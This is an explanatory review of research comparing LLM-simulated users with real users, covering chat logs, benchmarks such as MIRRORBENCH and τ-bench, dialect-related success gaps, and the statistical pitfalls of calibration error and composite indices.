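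English accounts for 53% of the turns in WildChat, Chinese for 13% and Russian for 12%. In a sample of English conversations, 62% of opening requests were for help with writing and 7% were about coding. The chatbots could only answer in text, so WildChat shows how people talk to an assistant but not how they instruct an agent that can take actions such as issuing refunds.

WildChat's users are not typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests, as WildChat's creators do, that people who find a chatbot on Hugging Face are probably more technical than average. *Trust No Bot* (2024) notes that the collection method may have attracted people with sensitive or disallowed requests. Automatic filters flagged over 10% of user turns as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

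Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with the activity of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat use most resembled that of Copilot's heaviest users. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot tasks over six months of 2024, but were never more than about a third of WildChat's. Although WildChat is a log of real users, its later part also contains huge numbers of prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation, which look like the output of programs. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of these prompts.

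### Whole conversations side by side

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It uses about 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat. In each conversation, a person spent at least four turns on a single task in one of 16 areas, such as nutrition or job applications. A model summarised the task in a phrase, such as "create a resume for an accounts assistant position", and a simulated user then attempted the task with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

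The comparison covers eight features of the user's side of the conversation. Two concern the user's actions, which are what the user asks for at each turn and how the user reacts to the answers. Three concern the user's state, which includes emotions, personal details and knowledge of the subject. The other three concern form, which includes length, language (readability and vocabulary) and errors. The table shows some of the results on form. The vocabulary score measures how long a text runs before its words become repetitive.

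| User | Turns | Words per conversation | Vocabulary score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | 59 | 9.2 |
| UserLM (a model trained on WildChat) | 7.4 | 90 | 21 | 10.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 7.0 | 418 | 112 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 4.3 | 309 | 113 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 5.0 | 659 | 153 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, persona tailored to the task | 7.0 | 2,102 | 130 | 6.5 |

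Every prompted model wrote at least twice as much as the people, with a much more varied vocabulary. These simulators would score very well on the counts in the previous section. Liu and colleagues also conclude that simulated users make fewer errors. This is true of GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, but the grammar checker flagged GPT-5.2 with a generic persona slightly more often than it flagged people.

The prompted simulators praised the assistant far more than people did and volunteered more about their families, their pasts and their plans. Tailored personas made the second problem worse. Liu and colleagues measured the gap with the total variation distance,

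$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| ,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of category $i$ among real and simulated users. It is 0% for identical distributions and 100% for distributions with nothing in common. For personal details it was 50% to 58% with generic personas and 78% to 92% with tailored ones. UserLM did much better, at 23%, though some of the test conversations come from the collection it learned from.

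An agent's task is easier when the customer explains everything unprompted, because the agent never has to work out what to ask. The simulators also made different requests than real users did. People applying for jobs mostly told the chatbot to write or edit a résumé, while GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, asked how to improve one.

Some of the difference may come from the assistant. GPT-3.5 answered in about three quarters of the original WildChat conversations, whereas the simulated users talked to GPT-4o-mini, and better answers should get more praise. The set-up also affected the turn counts, because simulated users couldn't leave before the fourth turn and had to stop after the tenth.

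Length statistics depend heavily on which conversations the researchers keep. In Liu and colleagues' selection from WildChat, real users wrote about 21 words per turn, far fewer than any prompted simulator. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat's multi-turn conversations more generally, and its real users averaged 113 words per turn, compared with 69 to 92 for its prompted simulators. The results probably differ because some people paste whole documents into the chat, which greatly raises the average, and Liu and colleagues' selection contains few such messages. The common complaint that simulated users are too wordy therefore holds for only part of WildChat.

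Real and simulated users differ more consistently in how they build up a request. In Tennenholtz and colleagues' data, real users took 4.3 turns on average, wrote highly detailed prompts 12% of the time, and refined their requests step by step 48% of the time. A simulator prompted with a summary of the real conversation took 8.6 turns, with 41% detailed prompts and 18% refinement. Telling it to keep to about four turns corrected the length, but it still wrote detailed prompts 38% of the time and refined its requests 20% of the time.

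Tennenholtz and colleagues blame the summary of the conversation that the simulator is given. Because it is written after the conversation is complete, it gives the simulator, at the first turn, information that the real user worked out along the way. The summary can also reflect the old assistant's behavior. If the user in the log was frustrated by an unhelpful assistant, the summary may describe the user as easily frustrated, and the simulated user may then get angry at a new assistant that does everything right.

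### Judging whether a user sounds human

In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the person in 795 conversations with a simulated user. They tried to keep the rest of each conversation the same by showing the assistant the real transcript, so that its replies followed the original course. The conversations came from four public data sets, only one of which, Chatbot Arena, comes from a public chatbot service. Volunteers wrote OASST1, and researchers collected ClariQ and QULAC to study clarifying questions in search.

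Three of the benchmark's six measures concern vocabulary. For these, the benchmark converts each simulated user's value $m$ to $z = (m - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for real users in the same data set, so 0 is the human average. For the other three, a judge model compares the simulated user with the real one, picks which of the two sounds more human, or applies a written rubric.

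The main result is that the simulators that sound most human do not always match human vocabulary. The judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the most human-like of the six simulators on every data set. But Claude's vocabulary was more varied than people's on ClariQ, and all six simulators used less varied vocabulary than people on QULAC. The QULAC result is weak evidence because the human messages there are very short, and short texts score high on measures of vocabulary variety.

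On ClariQ and QULAC, the judge picked Gemini and Claude as the more human user more often than it picked the humans. When Claude received only a short topic and no description of the user's intentions, it won 84% of the ClariQ comparisons, although the judge scored its similarity to the real user at only 0.19 out of 1. Its choices evidently depend on something other than whether the user is human, perhaps fluency. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the two models it preferred. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the similarity score on Chatbot Arena ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge.

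Human annotators agreed moderately well with Claude's scores, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.70. This agreement is enough to tell good simulators from bad ones, but not to show that a simulator passes for a person.

### Customers who did not buy

Most logs don't show what the user finally did, but Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, also had payment records. The logs contained 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. The payment records showed that 793 of these customers made a purchase.

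Chen cut 374 of the conversations off at up to three points, gave the simulator the conversation up to each point, and asked it to write the customer's next message. In one case, the real customer, a parent, wrote "Busy", while the simulator wrote "How much?" A second model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.40 points higher than the real ones for customers who never bought and 0.09 points higher for those who did. Among the non-buyers, 25% of real messages and 14% of simulated ones were classed as resisting, while 22% of real messages and 40% of simulated ones were classed as weighing up the purchase.

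The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45% of real customers but 75% of simulated ones seemed to be considering the offer. Tuning a sales agent on these simulated customers would lead it to pitch more.

Chen's headline statistic is less convincing than these figures. It is the non-buyers' error minus the buyers' error, and Chen counts any positive result as a failure of the simulator. But even the best possible simulator would fail this test. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far, and one is about to write "busy" and leave while the other is about to ask the price. The simulator can't tell them apart, so the best it can do is give each reply half the time, which overstates the first customer's interest and understates the second's. Roughly this pattern remained when Chen told the simulator that it was free to be uninterested or impatient. The average error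 nearly vanished, but the simulator still overstated non-buyers' interest by 0.10 and understated buyers' interest by 0.19. Chen takes this as evidence that prompting can't solve the problem, but it could equally mean that the prompt mostly worked.

The average error without that instruction was 0.24 steps. This figure doesn't depend on this argument, and it shows that the standard simulator's customers were too keen. A simulator based on DeepSeek gave very similar results. The test can't show whether simulated customers fall silent when real ones do, because every comparison starts from a message that the real customer sent. It also covers only one service, in a setting where people often refuse indirectly.

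### Whether simulated users push back

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, November 2026) applies the same next-message method to WildChat. It uses about 1,800 conversations in which the assistant either challenged or endorsed something the user had said, and measures how often the user then disputes the assistant's reply or insists on the original position.

| Who replies | After a challenge | After an endorsement | Difference |
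|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

The Claude rows come from only about 200 conversations. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, pushed back against agreement as often as against disagreement. Opus and Sonnet did react to disagreement, but they pushed back about twice as often as people after disagreement and more than twice as often after agreement. Most of these models matched people on at most one of two measures, the overall rate of pushback and the reaction to disagreement.

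Luna seemed to respond mainly to whether the assistant was correct. When the assistant endorsed a claim, Luna objected 16% of the time if another model judged the claim correct and 58% of the time if that model judged it incorrect. Real users objected 7% and 12% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

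If an agent misstates the returns policy and the simulated customer knows the correct one, the customer's objection gives the agent a second chance that most real customers wouldn't give, which could distort the agent's score. However, Huang didn't measure task success, and language models did all the labelling. With one alternative judge, the difference between Luna and real users was near zero.

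### Simulated searchers who know the answer

Search queries are a clearer example of simulated users knowing too much, because people search for what they don't yet know. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, used 100 short backstories. One describes a friend worried about their health after a trip to Britain during the mad cow outbreak. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans". A model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which contains terms the searcher would learn only from the results.

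The human queries come from 263 crowd workers who read the same backstories, not from search engine logs. Ma and colleagues counted a term as leaked if it was prominent in the relevant documents but appeared neither in the backstory nor in any worker's query. In 77,004 queries from eight models, 7.4% of the meaningful terms counted as leaked. Two of the prompts deliberately showed the model material from the documents, but an ordinary prompt gave almost the same rate, 6.8%. Human checkers judged that only 46% of a sample of the flagged terms would have required research, so the true rate is probably lower.

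A third of the queries from the ordinary prompt contained at least one flagged term. An explicit instruction to avoid unsupported terms reduced this to a fifth.

Leaked terms explained less than 2% of the variation in search scores, yet generated queries as a whole behaved very differently from human ones. People had graded 91% of the top results for the workers' queries, but only 59% for queries from the ordinary prompt. The usual quality score was lower for the generated queries (0.161) than for the workers' queries (0.203), but a score designed to handle ungraded documents was higher (0.213 versus 0.169). Much of the apparent drop in quality therefore reflects missing grades. Grades collected for human queries may not suit generated ones, and this alone can make a comparison misleading.

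### Requests to coding assistants

Coding is the area where researchers have gone from describing real requests to measuring how they affect an agent's success rate. The standard tests, the SWE-bench family, give an agent a bug report or feature request from the code-sharing site GitHub and run software tests on its solution. People wrote those reports for other developers rather than for agents, often in great detail.

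*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the benchmark's reports with 718 opening requests from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding-agent sessions that developers chose to make public. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem with at most minor context, compared with 7% of the benchmark's reports. The real requests were also more often casual (87%, compared with 6% for the benchmark).

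Kim and colleagues then cut 381 benchmark tasks down to the information that developers usually give and had GPT-5.4 reword them in a casual style. All seven models they tested solved fewer tasks, by 6.4 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped from 53.9% to 45.9%, and MiniMax M3 from 34.1% to 30.1%. One model rose from fourth place to second, but the scores around it were so close that the change means little.

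The drop came from missing information. Rewriting a full report in casual language changed the average success rate by 0.0 points for bug fixes and lowered it by 1.8 points for new features, and none of the individual changes was statistically significant. Removing the description of what the software should have done lowered the success rate for bug fixes by 8 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the computer set-up and other extras made almost no difference.

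The finding about style is limited because the rewritten requests are themselves generated. GPT-5.4 wrote them all to match the most common style in SWE-chat and kept error messages and file names intact. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4's imitation of a casual developer doesn't confuse agents, but it doesn't test the odd abbreviations, half-finished sentences and second-language English that a real log may contain. Some of the 6.4 points may also come from the scoring rather than the agents, since a sensible answer to a vague request can still fail tests written for a precise one. A real developer would probably reply and clarify, but in this experiment the agent got only one message.

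In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang rewrote benchmark tasks using patterns from developers' interactions with a coding assistant. Kim and colleagues later objected that the rewrites changed several properties of the tasks at once, so nobody can tell which changes affected the agents.

### What logs leave out

Logs are a poor source on dialect because they rarely record who is writing. WildChat stores a country, a state, the browser's language settings and a hashed IP address, but not age, education or the variety of English someone grew up with. Searching the text for known dialect features would find only the speakers who use those features when typing to a machine. Researchers could instead recruit people and ask for their chat histories, since donors can also answer questions about themselves. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) obtained 138,000 conversations from 300 ChatGPT users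 this way.

People may also change how they write to suit the system, in which case the log records what they learned to type rather than what they would have said. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, individual Copilot users' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex over six months, and their habits otherwise hardly changed, which suggests that people don't adapt gradually. They may still adapt in their first few conversations, or arrive with a style they picked up from search engines.

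Logs also overrepresent people for whom the system works. In a hypothetical example, 100 users succeed 90% of the time and hold 20 conversations each, while another 100 succeed 50% of the time and give up after two. The second group, half of the users, contributes only 9% of the conversations, so the success rate in the log is 86%, while the average user's is 70%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that frequent Copilot users did complete more of their tasks. If speakers of some dialect are among those who leave early, a test that copies the log will give them too little weight.

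Logged requests seldom come with a known correct answer. In Hicke and Tomlinson's study, two people judged whether the user's task had been completed in a sample of conversations, and they agreed on only 62% of them. Coding sessions are easier to evaluate because the finished code is available, and *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) builds a benchmark from SWE-chat sessions. Even in coding, much of the log is unusable for a given purpose. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) kept only 206 of 8,866 sessions, from 13 developers, because it required tasks that an agent could replay and at least three such tasks per developer. Outside coding, researchers who want both human wording and a known correct outcome usually have to assign people the task, so the goal is no longer the person's own.

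## Experiments that put people in the simulated user's place

In two studies from 2026, paid participants replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench. The tasks, the agent and the scoring program stayed the same, so any change in the agent's success rate had to come from the customer. In both studies, the agent succeeded less often with people than with most simulated customers. The size of the difference is hard to determine because one study chose its tasks in a way that exaggerates it, and the participants in both followed a script.

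### Eighteen retail tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Preethi Seshadri and colleagues recruited adults in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The US participants were either White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), each divided into three age bands. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. This made nine groups, eight of about 40 people and one of 22.

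Each person attempted four tasks in a chat window, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had removed names and moods from the task descriptions, so a task like Mei Davis's would no longer tell the customer to be sad or brief. They asked participants to make every request in the description, invent nothing and otherwise write as they normally would.

To choose the tasks, they first ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. Each task then had a simulated success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, and they picked three tasks at each of these six levels. They compared people with the simulator level by level, using the calibration error

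$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \, |h_i - s_i| ,$$

where $h_i$ is the agent's success rate with people on the tasks at level $i$, $s_i$ is its success rate with the simulated customer, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level, about one sixth.

With the US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, and the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. More than half of the error came from tasks at two levels of simulated success. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs.

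The simulated average on these 18 tasks is 50% because of how the tasks were selected, with six levels that average $(0+20+40+60+80+100)/6 = 50$. It therefore doesn't measure performance on the full benchmark. Over all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate with the same simulator was 67.8%.

With SAE speakers the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the simulated average, yet the calibration error for this group was 11.7 points. The agent did better with people than with the simulator at some levels and worse at others, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the average. If the six levels count equally, the agent's success rates with people were higher by a total of about 37 points and lower by a total of about 33. Dividing by six gives 0.6 points for the difference between these totals and 11.7 for their sum. A developer who checked only the average would have concluded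 that the simulator was accurate for these customers.

The choice of simulator also mattered. The nearly nine-point swing mentioned earlier was between Claude Sonnet 3.7 (67.0%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (75.9%) as the customer, on all 115 tasks. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues can't tell whether the newer model plays a customer differently because it is more capable or because it saw τ-bench tasks in training. The swing is larger than the five-point difference between simulated and human customers in the US.

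### The error that a perfect simulator would show

Part of the calibration error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. If the agent completes a task with the simulated customer 20% of the time in the long run, there is a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that it fails all five runs and the task is assigned to the 0% level. In a new set of conversations, with people or with the same simulator, the agent would on average succeed more often on tasks from the 0% level and less often on tasks from the 100% level. This regression to the mean is included in the calibration error because the researchers used the same five runs to choose the tasks and to measure the simulated success rate.

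Suppose, for a rough estimate, that the tasks' long-run success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task with $k$ successes in five runs then has an expected long-run rate of $(k+1)/7$, which is 14% for no successes and 86% for five. Even if people behaved exactly like the simulator, the calibration error would be about 9 points. Chance variation adds to this because the formula sums absolute differences and there are only three tasks per level. With that included, a perfect simulator would show an error of about 12 points for the SAE speakers as a whole, close to the measured error of 11.7.

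The expected error would be smaller if the agent nearly always completes some tasks and nearly always fails the rest, because regression to the mean would be weaker. Even so, the SAE result is at best weak evidence that the simulator misrepresents SAE speakers. The 20.3-point error for AAVE speakers, however, is too large to be explained by regression to the mean.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones. This conclusion rests on three tasks at each level. On the moderately difficult tasks, where the success rate with simulated users was 60%, a single task could have produced the whole gap. If people matched the simulator on two of the tasks and nearly always failed on the third, their average would be about $(60+60+0)/3 = 40$ percent, close to the 39.0% observed.

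The levels are also unstable. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks five more times, 11 tasks moved to a different level, which they took as a sign that task difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. Under the assumption above, however, repeating the runs with the same prompt would also move about 11 tasks. Using only these repeat runs in the comparison with people would have removed the regression effect from the calibration error, but not the chance variation.

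### Dialect, age and country

The table shows the results for the US participants. It gives the agent's success rate with people from each group and the calibration error in percentage points.

| Age | Success with SAE speakers | Success with AAVE speakers | Calibration error, SAE | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
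| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The 11.2-point gap between SAE and AAVE speakers remained significant (p < 0.001) in a statistical model that adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. In that model, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for SAE speakers as for AAVE speakers.

The gap widens with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 12 in the middle group and 19 among the oldest. The evidence for this widening is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. Seshadri and colleagues fitted a separate model to each age band and found significant gaps in the two older ones, but this doesn't test whether one gap is larger than another. By a rough calculation that treats conversations as independent, the 19-point gap exceeds the 8-point gap by only about 1.2 standard errors. The oldest AAVE group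 is also small, with 22 people.

Outside the US, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indian participants, 43.7% with Nigerians and 43.5% with Kenyans, and the differences between countries were not significant. Of these three groups, simulated users seemed to represent Indian participants worst, with a calibration error of 18.9 points, compared with 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans. This order could easily be noise, because none of the calibration errors has a margin of error and a group of 40 people provides only about 27 conversations at each level.

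#### Whether the gap comes from wording

The dialect gap doesn't prove that the agent misunderstands AAVE. Participants reported their own dialect by choosing the best description of their everyday English. The researchers kept only White participants who chose SAE and Black participants who chose AAVE, so dialect and race coincide completely in the data. They don't report checking whether the messages contained any features of AAVE.

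The reported message statistics are nearly identical for the two groups. SAE speakers wrote 12.6 words per turn and AAVE speakers 12.4. Their conversations had 15.0 and 14.9 turns, and 19.1% and 19.7% of their turns contained a polite word such as "please". These counts don't measure grammar, so they can't show whether the AAVE speakers wrote in dialect. Many people who speak AAVE at home may type standard English to a shop's chatbot, especially after reading a task description in standard English. If most of the AAVE speakers did so, dialect wording can't explain much of the gap.

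The gap is still serious because the same agent did worse on the same tasks with one group of people than with another, and runs with the standard simulator did not show this difference. To find out whether wording is the cause, a researcher has to keep a message's content fixed and change only its dialect.

### What went wrong

Seshadri and colleagues also compared the agent's actions with the correct ones. The table shows the share of conversations with each kind of error, and a conversation can have more than one kind.

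| Error | Simulated customer | SAE | AAVE | India | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action, wrong details | 32.2% | 25.2% | 39.0% | 33.3% | 38.5% | 33.8% |
| Missing action | 17.8% | 18.5% | 23.0% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 22.3% |
| Unneeded action | 5.6% | 9.5% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Missing or wrong information for the customer | 31.4% | 16.2% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 23.6% | 21.7% |

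Results for SAE and AAVE speakers differ mainly in the first row, where the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as exchanging the correct lamp for the wrong model. The agent could make this error by misreading the customer's English, or by correctly following a participant who had picked a different model from the one in the description.

The agent failed to give required information more often with the simulated customer than with people, and it took unneeded actions less often. In the simulated conversations, missing or wrong information was about as common as wrong details, so a developer who used them to decide what to fix would give the two problems equal priority. In every group of people in the table, wrong details were at least one and a half times as common as missing or wrong information.

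The researchers then read 45 failed conversations with the simulator and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who was at fault. With the simulator, they blamed the agent alone in 22 cases and the customer alone in 18. With people, they blamed the agent in 11 and the customer in 28. They attributed the difference to the ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance that people bring to a conversation.

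Some of these human mistakes would not be mistakes in a real shop. If a participant playing Mei Davis forgets to ask how much the exchange would have saved, the agent never mentions $41.64 and scores 0. A real customer who doesn't ask for the amount presumably doesn't need it. The success rate with participants therefore depends partly on how well paid participants remember their written instructions, which real customers don't have.

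### People on all 165 tasks

The other study avoids several of these problems. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Xuhui Zhou and colleagues had 451 US participants play the customer in τ-bench, covering every retail and airline task. Three different people attempted each task, producing 495 conversations, and then filled in a survey about the agent. The agent was GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4o. The same agent then attempted all the tasks with each of 31 simulated customers.

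The researchers kept a conversation only if GPT-5 classified the role-play as acceptable and the survey response as responsible. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a human reader accepted, and accepted 2 of the 11 that the reader rejected. The filter therefore removed careless participants, but it may also have removed some people whose behavior was unusual for a customer.

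#### How people and simulators behaved

Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of those GPT-4o wrote as a customer. People used a polite word in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar difference in politeness (19.9% for people and 39.2% for GPT-4o), but in their data the average message length was about the same for both. Average lengths can match even when people mix very short messages with long ones.

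In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the participant took eight.

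People and GPT-4o also reacted differently when the agent made a mistake. In an airline task, the agent opened a booking for the wrong route. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised for its own uncertainty and told the agent to go ahead and add three bags. GPT-4o switched to a different request or approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. It also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people (14.6% against 7.3%), even when the task description was clear.

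Zhou and colleagues counted these behaviors with word lists and text patterns. They counted every "instead" as a change of approach, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The figures therefore show how often a kind of phrase appears in the whole conversation, not how customers respond to a particular error.

#### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

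$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1 - E) + V\bigr) .$$

The four $D$ terms cover style, the amount of information per message, clarification, and reactions to errors. $E$ is the calibration error as a fraction, and $V$ measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's. For each behavior, the researchers compare the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$ using

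$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100 ,$$

which is 100 when the rates are equal. For short messages, GPT-4o scores $2 \times 1.0/30.0 \times 100$, or about 7. For politeness it scores about 48. Each $D$ term is the average of several such scores.

The table gives the index and its parts for people, comparing separate batches of participants, and for four of the simulators.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Ratings | Calibration error (points) | Index |
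|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, but it was well below the human score of 92.7. The simulators fell furthest short on style, where none scored above 61.

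Judged by calibration error, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced human outcomes better than any other simulator, yet it ranks 28th of 31 on the index. It differs from people by 8.1 points, the same amount by which one batch of people differs from another. These calibration errors are more trustworthy than those in *Lost in Simulation*, because a task's difficulty is its average success rate over all 31 simulators, which chance affects less than the results of five runs.

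Outcomes have little influence on the index because calibration has a weight of only one sixth. A simulator with a calibration error of 22 points scores only about 2.3 index points lower than one with an error of 8. A developer who wants to know whether a success rate will hold for people should look at the calibration error instead of the index. Zhou and colleagues themselves advise reporting the index's parts separately.

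Another weakness of the behavioral part of the index is that it can miss a simulator's faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* planted ten faults in a simulator, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal, and the behavioral measure from Zhou and colleagues' study detected none of them. The tasks were building apps, documents and designs, so the measure might do better in customer service. But a simulated customer can still write messages of human-like length and politeness while asking for the wrong thing.

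### Why the agent did better with simulators

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, completing up to 77.8%. It did worse with four models trained to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' trouble following the task description.

The study attributes the higher rates to simulators giving the agent an "easy mode", in which the simulated customer supplies all the details, stays cooperative and doesn't get annoyed. The transcripts fit this explanation, but the study doesn't test it. A test could, for example, make a simulator withhold details and change nothing else.

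Participants' mistakes are another possible cause. If people forget part of the description or pick the wrong option, the agent's score falls even when it handles the conversation well. In the 90 failed conversations that Seshadri and colleagues examined, human customers were at fault more often than simulated ones.

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study and labeled the causes of failure with help from a language model. When three models played the customer with the standard prompt, the share of failures due to the customer differed by 8 to 14 percentage points from the share with human customers, compared with 22 points in Seshadri and colleagues' smaller sample. The agent's overall success rate differed from its rate with human customers by 9 points for one model and 21 points for the other two.

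Kantharuban and Mueller also tested whether a simulated conversation ends the same way as a human conversation on the same task. The standard simulators scored between 0.50 and 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and a coin flip would score about 0.49. The scores may be low partly because people also disagree with each other, but the study gives no human baseline for this test. Simulators with more human-like personas often did worse than the standard prompt on outcome measures like this one, which is further evidence that a simulator can sound human without producing the right score.

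#### Success as the customer sees it

Participants' judgments of success often differed from τ-bench's scores. They said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored 0, and they described 33% of those it scored 1 as failed or only partly successful.

Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the automatic score misses much of what customers care about. The score does count correct refusals as successes alongside completed tasks, and a customer may regard a refusal as a failure. But participants couldn't see the shop's database, so someone who received a polite confirmation of the wrong exchange could easily have reported a success. The disagreement shows that "success with real users" has at least two meanings, and a simulator that predicts the benchmark's score may still predict customer satisfaction poorly.

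### Participants were playing a part

In both studies, people acted out someone else's problem from a written description. They had no money at stake and no parcel to return, and their only reason to give up was boredom. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from pursuing a genuine need.

The description also gave participants vocabulary. One retail task specifies a keyboard with "clicky switches" and a thermostat "compatible with Google Home". A participant is likely to reuse these words, much as the recruit in de Vries and colleagues' example reused the wording of a restaurant script. A real customer might have called the keyboard "the loud kind" and not known what the thermostat worked with. Wording therefore probably differs less between simulators and participants than between simulators and real customers.

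Success rates could be higher or lower with real customers than with role-players. Real customers know what they want and won't misread their own instructions, which should help the agent. They also have unclear goals, make irrelevant complaints and describe their orders wrongly, which should make its job harder. Neither study can show which effect is larger, so 63.6% is an estimate of success with role-playing Americans, 89% of whom gave English as their main language, and not with a shop's customers.

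### Agreement with human ratings

The strongest evidence in favour of simulated users comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers used nine AI assistants for maths tutoring or document writing. The workers chose their own maths problem or document topic, such as a recipe for a grandmother's biscuits, so their goals were closer to real ones than a τ-bench customer's. They rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

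GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same assistants and rated those conversations. The researchers averaged the ratings within each of 27 groups. Each group paired one assistant with one of three difficulty levels for tutoring, or one of three document types for writing. With a basic simulator, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing, where 1 would mean that both ranked the groups in the same order. When the simulator also received a description of the individual user, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

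These figures are better than they look, because GPT-4o's ratings did not fully match people's even on the original human conversations, where the correlations were 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing. In tutoring, replacing the person therefore lowered the correlation only a little further. Human ratings also vary. When two workers wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 42% of pairs. In 35% of such pairs in tutoring, one worker reached the correct answer and the other did not. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a human one.

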